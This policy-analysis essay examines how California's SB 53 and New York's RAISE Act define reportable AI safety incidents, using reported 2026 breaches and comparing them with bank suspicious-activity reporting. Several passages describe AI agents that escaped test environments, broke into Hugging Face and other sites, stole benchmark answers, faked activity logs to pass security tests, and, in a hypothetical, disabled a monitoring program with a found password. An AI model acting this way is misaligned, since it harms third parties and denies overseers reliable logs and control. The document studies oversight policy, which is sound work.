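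Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one involving the German website. The article doesn't cite an official decision on each incident, but its conclusion is probably right for the three parts of the law's definition that require harm, because none of the accounts mentions an injury or damage close to $1 billion. The companies disclosed most of these incidents voluntarily, and journalists found the German one.

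### An earlier draft might have covered the breach

The requirement for physical injury entered the bill late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed one version for a hearing on July 16, 2025, and another for a hearing on September 11. The definition of a critical safety incident changed a lot in those two months:

| Limb | July 2025 version | September 2025 version, which became law |
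|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Unauthorized access to, modification of or copying out of a foundation model's weights; no harm required | The same acts involving a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Harm from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident |
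| Loss of control | Must cause death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, and must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July version of the loss-of-control limb set no minimum amount of property damage. Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. If that cost counts as damage to "rights in money or property", OpenAI would have had to report the breach under the July version. The theft of a model's weights would also have been reportable as soon as the developer discovered it, even if nobody had used the weights yet.

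According to the September analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), published in the San Francisco Public Press, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the tech industry. One change, however, broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries required from over 100 to over 50. This made no difference to the 2026 incidents, in which nobody is known to have been hurt.

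Lawmakers had a reason to change the July wording, which might have required a developer to report an agent that escaped its developer's control and deleted one customer's spreadsheet. But lawmakers could have fixed this by setting a minimum, such as $100,000 in damage. Instead they removed property damage from that part of the definition, which also removed the most likely consequence of an agent breaking into another company.

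### Reports about things everyone already knows

Arnold and Llerena criticize laws like SB 53, arguing that if companies have to report only deaths and massive damage, the government and the public will learn nothing new from the reports. A disaster that kills 50 people will be on the news long before the developer's 15-day reporting deadline.

This criticism is mostly right, but a mandatory report can still reveal an AI model's role in a disaster that everyone already knows about. Health officials might trace an outbreak to a laboratory without finding out that a model had helped someone there make the pathogen. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July, when Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. The public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later.

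But it wouldn't provide much more than that, because California's form asks for little detail. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face breach that such a report could leave unanswered: how hard it was to get out of the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before that should have warned it.

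A high harm threshold can leave *near misses* unreported. These are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, and a regulator can learn from them before anything worse happens. OpenAI's agents hijacked the German website in May, and the company detected irregular activity that month. In June, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed nonpublic data on Australian government websites. If the law had required a report within 15 days of discovering each event, and if OpenAI had recognized what was happening at the time, California could have learned by the middle of June that the company's agents were escaping.

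The Office of Emergency Services might not have been able to do much with this warning, because SB 53 doesn't let it order a company to stop a test. But it could have passed the report on, and someone in government could have asked OpenAI, before the agents reached Hugging Face, what it was doing about the problem.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's account of his lawsuit. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article about the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If both figures are right, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed roughly two-thirds of the incidents.

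These numbers come from one side of a lawsuit. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor. But if the complaint describes them accurately, OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents dozens of times, and the loss-of-control part of the legal definition would still cover only cases where someone died or was hurt.

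OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. If OpenAI is right about the other labs, they may have had many incidents that SB 53 didn't require them to report.

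The state got its information from OpenAI by investigating, and served the company with an investigative subpoena in October, three months after the breach. An investigation can produce far more detail than California's short form. But the attorney general needs a reason to open one, and here the reason was an attack that was already public.

### The case for a narrow law

Defenders of SB 53 reply that lawmakers made it narrow on purpose. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Lawmakers therefore had no reason to expect many reports in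 the first year.

*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, makes the fullest argument for this approach. It praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones, which leaves companies room to experiment. The foundation also worries that reporting could become a formality. Large developers must send quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even if nothing has changed, and the foundation warns that these could bury information about real dangers. Incident reports could do the same if the law required too many of them.

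Some opponents thought even the narrow version required too much. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, complained that companies would spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

The paperwork argument justifies having a threshold, but not the one California chose. A law can require an AI company to file a report when its agents break into another organization without requiring one for every phishing email its staff receive. If OpenAI had filed a short report on each of its 80 incidents, one official could have read them all.

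The Reason Foundation's preference for demonstrated risks now also supports a broader definition. Its article discusses SB 53 as a newly signed law, before any of these breaches became public. At that time, an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking a stranger was largely a hypothetical risk. This has now happened at several companies, but a demonstrated risk is not enough to meet the harm-based parts of SB 53's definition, which require an injury or an enormous financial loss.

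Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the governor and lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve. This is a fair defense of starting with a narrow law, but the annual review the statute requires doesn't cover the definition of an incident. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law, and in November the governor's expert panel recommended expanding incident reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

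### What zero reports would mean

California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't appear to have published a count of the incident reports it has received as of mid-November 2026, and its first annual summary is due in 2027. The count may well be zero, since the best-known incidents of the year didn't qualify.

If it is zero, either none of the dangerous incidents of 2026 met the definition, or a company didn't report an incident that did. The first explanation fits Snow's testimony. As for the second, Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

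Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. After the law took effect, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article for corporate lawyers, noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering interim contact details instead.

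A company's silence is weak evidence that it had no incidents. KQED made this point in July about Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, none of which had revealed a model escaping from its test environment. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards.

A high threshold makes silence even harder to interpret. Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to report everything it should or to report nothing. If the threshold is so high that the company has only a 5 percent chance of a reportable incident each year, an honest company will report nothing in 95 percent of years, and a dishonest one will never report. After a year without reports, the official should raise the probability that the company is dishonest from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

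Now suppose that a broader definition covers an average of five independent incidents a year. An honest company would then have less than a 1 percent chance of a year with nothing to report. If the company reported nothing for a year, the official could be more than 99 percent confident that it was hiding something, and would have good reason to ask the attorney general to investigate.

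## Risk-based triggers in New York and California

Lawmakers add risk-based triggers so that companies report while there is still time to act. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, the state can still warn other agencies, help trace the thief and prepare for what the model might be used for. Once someone has died, it is too late for most of that. A model can also develop potentially dangerous capabilities without hurting anyone. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 2026 text that replaced the state's original version, gives a related reason in its findings: reports help the government notice when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public.

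### What "increased risk" leaves open

Nobody can confirm an increased risk the way a doctor confirms a broken arm, because an AI agent's activity log doesn't show the probability that the model will one day help to kill 100 people. The state laws leave a company that has to report "increased risk" to decide what the risk has increased from, by how much, what evidence would show it, and whose judgment counts.

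The hardest part is choosing the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A stolen model is more dangerous than it was the day before, because someone new has it. But a model that escapes from a test was just as capable of escaping the day before, and only the company's knowledge has changed. If the baseline is what the company previously believed, a company that already expected escapes can say it learned nothing from this one. It would then report less than a company that was surprised. If the baseline is the risk from older models, almost every new model increases the risk, with or without an incident.

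It is also unclear how large an increase in risk must be to require a report. If a company's estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from one in a million to two in a million, the estimated risk has doubled but is still tiny. New York's original law set no minimum increase. California requires a material increase but gives no number.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a new model tends to look for ways around its restrictions, and that a model with this tendency is 20 times as likely to escape from a test as one without it. If the model escapes, she should raise her estimate to about 17 percent. A colleague who reads the same log but blames a badly configured network may think any model would have escaped. He would then keep his estimate at 1 percent and see no increased risk.

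The company first decides whether an incident must be reported, but the attorney general can challenge that decision and a court may settle it. By then, the attorney general and the court may know about a second, worse incident that makes the first look like an obvious warning. New York's new office could reduce this uncertainty because the amended Act lets it adopt rules, which could include examples of reportable incidents.

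### New York's original safety incident

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that both houses passed in June 2025, called the reportable event a "safety incident". One kind of safety incident was a known case of *critical harm*, in which a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it.

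The definition also covered four kinds of event that might hurt nobody:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model.

An event of one of these kinds was reportable only if it occurred in a way that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Whether a company had to report depended almost entirely on this condition, because the list of events would have excluded very little. For example, agents often take steps that nobody asked for, and someone who borrows a friend's password to use a chatbot may be using it without authorization.

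A developer had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. As in the amended law, a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred was enough to start the 72 hours. The report needed only the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualified, so deciding whether to send it could take much longer than the few minutes needed to write it.

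For example, suppose a developer discovers on a Friday that someone used an employee's account to copy the weights of an unreleased model to an unknown server. The theft is on the list. The thief can now remove the model's safety training and run it where the developer can't see, and the developer's tests show that the model gives expert help with dangerous pathogens. A cautious lawyer would tell the company to report the theft by Monday, even without evidence that the thief wants to hurt anyone.

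Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow computer. The agent finds an administrator's password in a file, uses it to switch off a monitoring program that is taking up memory, and says so in its summary. Nobody asked for this, and a control has failed, so the event is on the list too. But the lawyer can point out that the agent hid nothing, that an earlier model did the same in testing, and that a memory problem is far from causing 100 deaths. By that reasoning, the risk hasn't increased and the company doesn't have to report. A colleague could use the same wording to argue for a report, because a model that switches off its own monitoring could do far more damage in another setting.

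The size of the penalty might determine which events the company reports. As in the earlier examples, suppose that a report costs $500,000 and the state has a 10 percent chance of discovering an unreported event. Suppose also that the state would count the theft as reportable with 90 percent probability and the agent's behavior with 30 percent. Under the original $10 million maximum for a first violation, not reporting would cost an average of $900,000 for the theft and $300,000 for the agent's behavior, so the company would report only the theft. Under the $30 million maximum for later violations, not reporting the agent's behavior would also cost an average of $900,000, so the company would report both.

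### Reactions to the bill, and what the amendment removed

eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* explained to its readers that reportable incidents could include "alarming behavior from the models themselves". This is a fair summary in plain English, but engineers differ in what alarms them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that the bill made developers responsible for anticipating whether their models could cause critical harm.

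The best-known industry opponents had broader complaints. TechRepublic's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2025) describes a campaign by Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI president Greg Brockman. The group argued that state AI laws would "stifle innovation" and create a patchwork of rules. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, told the IAPP that it required less of companies than they had already promised voluntarily.

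New York enacted the bill on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The 2026 amendment then repealed the new article and replaced its definition with California's. This partly answered the complaint about a patchwork, but it also removed most of the events that could be reportable without causing harm:

| Event that causes no injury or large financial loss | Original definition | Amended definition |
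|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| A developer accidentally releases the weights | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| An outsider uses an unreleased model without permission | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| An important safety control fails | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Reportable only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the other conditions of the deception limb hold |
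| An agent breaks into another company on its own initiative | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Reportable only under the same deception limb |

Under the amended law, the company in the first example would not have to report the stolen weights. It would not have to report the agent that switched off the monitoring program either, because the agent openly described what it had done.

The amendment also partly broadened the law by lowering the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from at least 100 to more than 50, and by making a single injury enough if it results from stolen model weights or loss of control. But these changes matter only after someone is hurt. Of the four parts of the definition, only the one on deception can give the state the early warning that the legislature called essential in its findings.

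Because the amendment replaced the original wording before any duties began, there is no body of reports showing how companies would have interpreted it.

### The elements of the deception limb

A company has to report under the deception limb only if every element is present.

The laws don't define **"deceptive techniques."** A model that writes false entries in its activity log has probably deceived its developer, but one that exploits a software flaw to leave its test environment has not necessarily done so. Lawyers could still argue about whether the model must intend to mislead, and how to prove intent.

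**Against the developer.** Using stolen passwords to enter another company's servers isn't enough, because it deceives that company and not the developer.

**To subvert controls or monitoring.** The deception must also help the model get around its developer's supervision. Arnold and Llerena mention a model that was supposed to update a web app but instead took a screenshot of a fake version. This was cheating on a task, and it would probably not qualify unless the fake also helped the model escape supervision.

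A model's deception counts as an incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. If a developer tests whether a model can fool its monitors and the model succeeds, the developer doesn't have to report the result. A developer might try to widen this exclusion by describing its tests as designed to elicit any kind of unsafe behavior.

The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates" materially increased catastrophic risk. That sounds stricter than New York's original wording, which required evidence of an increase of any size. A catastrophic risk is by definition material, so the company has to decide whether a material risk has materially increased.

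### Applying the deception limb to the Hugging Face breach

Arnold and Llerena analyzed the breach in July and thought it might meet some of these elements, but doubted that it met all of them. OpenAI's agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the company's test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

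Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. As far as they knew, OpenAI hadn't designed its hacking test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, to produce an attack on a real company.

They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make an agent potentially more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models. The breach was also far from the disasters the law describes.

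METR's later findings strengthen the case for deception. Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reported that they had used their message board to discuss ways to pass security tests. If OpenAI used those logs to supervise the agents, faking them looks like deception meant to subvert monitoring. A lawyer for the company could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system rather than evade OpenAI's controls.

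The evidence on catastrophic risk is more mixed. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that no human had ordered, which makes a larger attack easier to imagine. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* also reports an allegation that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

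On the other hand, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests. Stealing test answers doesn't show that the agents would attack a hospital. The deception elements now look more likely to be met than they did in July, but a company could still reasonably dispute that catastrophic risk increased.

California's attorney general has called OpenAI's testing a danger to the public. His lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But neither CBS News nor IBTimes UK mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident. The attorney general may not think the breach was reportable, or he may just consider the other claims easier to prove.

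### Having to know the answer before reporting

Arnold and Llerena object to requiring a basic report only if several disputed conditions all hold. Each doubtful condition lowers the probability that the event qualifies. Suppose that in July a lawyer gave a 60 percent chance that the agents had used deception, 80 percent that they had used it against OpenAI's controls or monitoring, 80 percent that the evaluation exclusion didn't apply, and 30 percent that the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. If these judgments are independent, the chance that the breach qualified was about 12 percent. Suppose the lawyer then learns about the faked logs and raises the first two figures to 95 percent. The chance rises only to about 22 percent, because the risk condition is still at 30 percent.

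These percentages are guesses, but the problem they illustrate is real. OpenAI knew by July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If that counts as discovering the incident, a report would have been due by August 5. A state official testified on August 10 that the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. The public evidence about the faked logs came after both dates, when METR published its findings in late August. OpenAI may have known about the faked logs sooner, but it had to tell the state about them only if the breach was reportable.

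Arnold and Llerena describe a circular problem in which the state gets the details of an event only if the developer has already concluded that it qualifies as an incident.

A defender of the law could reply that the developer has the logs and can investigate before the deadline. Both states let companies amend their reports, and New York requires only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. These rules help more with uncertainty about facts, such as whether an agent falsified a log, than with disagreement over whether agreed facts amount to materially increased risk.

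### Over-reporting or narrow reading

Under California's current penalties, companies are more likely to read the definition narrowly. If an event has a 22 percent chance of qualifying, the expected fine for not reporting it is at most $220,000, even if the state is certain to find out. This is less than half the $500,000 cost of a report in the example. New York's $3 million maximum for later violations would make reporting worthwhile only if discovery were very likely.

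Companies have even more reason to read the definition narrowly because they must explain in the report why the event qualifies. To report deception, a company has to tell the state in writing that its model deceived the company and that the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The report is exempt from public records requests, but New York's office must consider passing it to the attorney general, who can sue the company. Companies would also be reluctant to report that a malfunctioning model injured someone, but they wouldn't have to say that their own product had increased the risk of catastrophe.

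The exception is an event that is already public. Staying silent may then save the company only the $50,000 extra cost of a short report. If the event has a 12 percent chance of being reportable and the fine is $1 million, silence would cost up to $120,000 on average, so a company might report just in case. Companies are therefore most likely to report defensively under this part of the definition when the state would learn the least from a report.

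There is little observed behavior to test these predictions against. No report under the deception provision is publicly known, which could be because companies read the law narrowly or because the incidents of 2026 didn't qualify.

A dispute from February may show how a developer treats ambiguous safety wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report that limited when the extra safeguards applied, so it resolved the ambiguity in its own favor. But this is one case, and it concerned OpenAI's own framework rather than a decision about reporting an incident.

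In August, OpenAI proposed changing California's law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The trigger would still be risk-based, because the conduct would only have to be capable of causing the harm, but nobody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly meet this trigger, but an agent that deceived OpenAI's own monitors without threatening another company would not.

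## Defensive reporting by banks

The AI reporting laws are too new to show how companies behave when a vague duty comes with large fines, but US banks have had such a duty since 1996. A bank must file a *suspicious activity report* when a transaction looks as though it may involve a crime. Banks send these reports to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which shares them with law enforcement agencies and regulators.

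FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual for federal bank examiners, lists what banks must report. The list includes insider crimes of any amount, and other crimes of at least $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect or $25,000 if it can't. The vaguest category covers transactions of $5,000 or more when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve money laundering, are meant to evade reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose.

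Suppose a restaurant that usually deposits $3,000 a week deposits $9,500 in cash on each of three consecutive days. Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. The owner may be splitting up a larger sum to avoid such a report, or the restaurant may have catered three weddings. The bank has 30 days to decide whether to report the deposits as suspicious, and it doesn't have to prove a crime.

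The legal definition of suspicious activity is deliberately vague. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains that a precise definition would let money launderers stay just outside it, and that uncertainty makes banks keep learning how laundering works.

Banks can pay heavily for failing to report. In 2004, Riggs Bank received a $25 million penalty and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million in penalties and forfeitures, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Monetary penalties have also become more common. *AML Enforcement, Banks, and the Real Economy* (Agca, Slutsky and Zeume, 2024) cites a consulting firm's finding that about half of anti-money-laundering enforcement actions included a monetary penalty from 2002 to 2011, compared with about 90 percent from 2012 to 2015. In fiscal 2025, three cases, including one against TD Bank, brought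 over $1.3 billion in penalties, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

A bank loses little except staff time when it files an unnecessary report. Federal law protects it from lawsuits by the customers it reports, even when the report wasn't required. "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much," Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, says in a Thomson Reuters Institute article (Butler, *More SARs, not better ones*).

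### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

In the reporting model described earlier, a higher penalty lowers the cutoff at which a company reports. Takáts also considers the government, asking what it can still learn from the reports once the cutoff has fallen.

His model is algebraic, and the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are money laundering. Monitoring gives the bank a private signal about each one, high or low, that is right 90 percent of the time. The bank gets high signals for 90 laundering transactions and 90 innocent ones, so a transaction with a high signal has a 50 percent chance of being laundering. It gets low signals for 10 laundering transactions and 810 innocent ones, so a transaction with a low signal has about a 1.2 percent chance of being laundering.

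The government sees only whether the bank filed a report. Takáts assumes that a short form can't convey how worried the bank was, and that nobody can reconstruct its signal afterwards. So the government picks one level of effort for investigating reported transactions and another for the rest. Suppose that when the bank reports only high signals, the government uncovers 82 percent of the laundering among reported transactions and 2 percent among unreported ones. The government fines the bank whenever it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

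If a bank does not report a transaction with a low signal, it pays on average 1.2 percent × 2 percent × the fine. If a report costs $200, the bank prefers not to report these transactions until the fine reaches $820,000. Above that, it reports every transaction.

The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $20 per transaction, the fine has to be at least about $31,000, or the bank saves money by not monitoring at all.

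| Fine for missed laundering | Transactions reported | Laundering transactions uncovered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 |
| $31,000 to $820,000 | 180 | 74 |
| Above $820,000 | 1,000 | 16 |

With the highest fine, the government receives a report on every laundering transaction but can't tell which reports those are. Checking 1,000 equally doubtful transactions as thoroughly as it checked 180 would cost too much, so it checks each one less thoroughly and uncovers no more laundering than it would without any reports. Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls once tax rates get too high.

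Real banks have many degrees of suspicion, so a rising fine would lower their cutoff gradually, and the reports would lose value gradually too.

Takáts also finds that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful. The government then has more reason to investigate, even transactions that nobody reported. A bank that fails to report is therefore more likely to be caught, so the same fine gives it a stronger incentive to report. For this reason, he considers the higher fines after the September 11 attacks an understandable mistake.

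In his data, FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999, even though estimates of the amount of laundering were roughly flat.

This pattern fits the model but doesn't prove it, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered. Prosecutors may have turned to other work after the attacks. A bank's report could also help convict someone of fraud without adding to the count of money laundering cases.

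Takáts suggests lowering fines, or promising not to fine banks with good reporting records for a period. He would also charge banks a fee for each report, because every additional report makes the others less informative, an effect the bank otherwise ignores. With a $100 fee in the example, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $1.23 million instead of $820,000. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, since they are meant to discourage doubtful reports, not to raise money.

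### How dilution depends on reading and searching

A simpler hypothetical example shows why it matters how an authority handles its reports. Suppose 20 serious events happen in a year. Under a narrow rule, companies report 5 of them, and the authority's staff read all 5 reports. Under a broad rule, companies send 2,000 reports that include all 20 serious events, but the staff have time to read only 200. If they choose these at random, they can expect to find 2 serious events, and have about a 12 percent chance of finding none. They would have to read 500 reports to expect to find 5.

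Sorting can reverse this result. Suppose the form includes a few questions about severity, and the staff read the 200 reports that look worst. If these include 15 of the 20 serious events, the staff find three times as many under the broad rule as under the narrow one. Even crude sorting would be enough, because they find more under the broad rule once the 200 reports include 6 of the 20.

A searchable database can make a report useful even if nobody reads it when it is filed. If the police arrest someone a year later, they can look up the name and find the report. This can strengthen a case that is already open, but it comes too late to warn anyone.

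Even if the authority reads only 200 reports at random, finding 2 serious events among them suggests that there are about 20 in all the reports. With only the 5 reports filed under the narrow rule, the authority would have no sign that another 15 events happened.

### The growth in reports

The figures for 2000 to 2007 come from GAO, and those for 2025 from Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026):

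| Calendar year | Reports from banks, thrifts and credit unions | Reports from all filers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 162,720 | 163,184 |
| 2004 | 381,671 | 689,414 |
| 2007 | 649,176 | 1,250,439 |
| 2025 | Over 2.19 million | Over 4.1 million |

Part of the growth in the last column came from extending the duty to other businesses, such as money transmitters, but that doesn't explain the growth among banks. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* estimates that banks would have filed about 600,000 reports in 2014 if the trend from before the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had continued. They filed 927,000, although the Act didn't directly expand what banks had to report.

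In October 2004, FinCEN's director, William Fox, told bankers and their lawyers that banks were increasingly engaged in "defensive filing", his term for defensive reporting, often on the advice of lawyers or risk managers. BankersOnline's *FinCEN Director Bewails "Defensive Filing"* quotes him calling banks' fear of looking soft on money laundering or terrorism "somewhat justifiable" in substance, and blaming examiners who judged a bank by how many reports similar banks had filed. He warned that needless reports dilute the useful ones and put information about innocent customers into a government computer.

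GAO's 2009 investigation found defensive reporting harder to identify. Most of the banks it interviewed said the practice had contributed to the increase in reports, but banks that filed many reports generally denied doing it themselves. FinCEN and another regulator had each looked for it and found little evidence. They also disagreed about what counted as defensive reporting. FinCEN officials said a bank that reported when unsure was simply meeting its obligation.

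GAO's interviewees most often attributed the increase in reports to two other causes: automated monitoring, which flags far more unusual transactions than employees could find by hand, and the well-publicized penalties, which had made banks look more closely at their customers. Looking more closely can produce better reports as well as more of them, so no one can tell from the total alone how much reporting is defensive.

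Two studies of Italian banks reach different conclusions. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, including more high-quality ones. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian banks gave up accuracy in favor of deterrence and were likely to be reporting too much. The inspection study is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting, and it shows that a regulator can increase pressure without making the reports worse.

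### How often investigators use the reports

In 2017, monitoring systems at 17 large US banks produced 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed 640,000 reports. Law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports, or roughly 26,000. *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, cites these figures from a banking industry group's survey.

FinCEN's figures give mixed evidence of how useful the reports are. In fiscal 2025, about 20,000 reports, or 0.4 percent of the 4.8 million filed that year, named people whom the FBI was investigating under five of its crime programs. But other agencies also use the reports, and some reports become useful only years later. Officials searched FinCEN's data, which includes other kinds of reports, almost 64 million times during the year.

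About 12 percent of the investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators in fiscal 2025 began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act, usually a suspicious activity report. But almost 89 percent had at least one such report on file about the main suspect, so reports were often available as supporting evidence in cases they did not start. A searchable database therefore preserves much of the value that would be lost in Takáts's model, though less of the early warning.

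GAO reported in 2020 that more than 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies used Bank Secrecy Act reports. In FinCEN's survey for fiscal 2025, 91 percent of respondents who searched the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, although FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may make the results less reliable. But according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), nobody can say with confidence what share of reports matters, because agencies usually don't track this. Banks therefore get little feedback on which reports they could have left out.

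A clear rule removes the need for defensive reporting, but it can still produce many unread reports if its threshold is too low. Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 whether or not they seem suspicious, but law enforcement accessed only about 5.4 percent of these reports through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The government set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that adjusting it would have raised the threshold to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent a year since 2014.

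### The October 2025 guidance

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and four other federal regulators published answers to banks' questions about suspicious activity reports. The answers gave relief that the industry had long asked for, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN and banking agencies release updated SAR guidance*. FinCEN (2025) told banks that a deposit close to $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a report. In the restaurant example, the bank would need some reason to suspect that the owner was avoiding the $10,000 threshold.

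The guidance also says that banks don't have to review a customer separately after filing a report to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and banks and examiners had come to treat this as a requirement to conduct reviews. Under the guidance, banks also don't have to document a decision not to report.

That last point affects the incentives most directly. If a bank has to write a memo explaining why it didn't file a report, filing one may be easier. Dropping the memo makes it easier not to file, so it discourages reporting, as Takáts's fee on reports would. But the guidance doesn't change the law or the fines for missed laundering.

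Richards doesn't expect it to change the published totals, because they never included follow-up reports on continuing activity. Butler expects AI agents to raise the totals, because they could let a small compliance team complete dozens of cases a week instead of a handful. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology could make reports so cheap to file that banks would raise too many false alarms.

### When banks are too lax

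Takáts treats banks as "honest informants" who want to avoid fines. Gao and colleagues instead assume that some banks tolerate criminal customers because they need the revenue.

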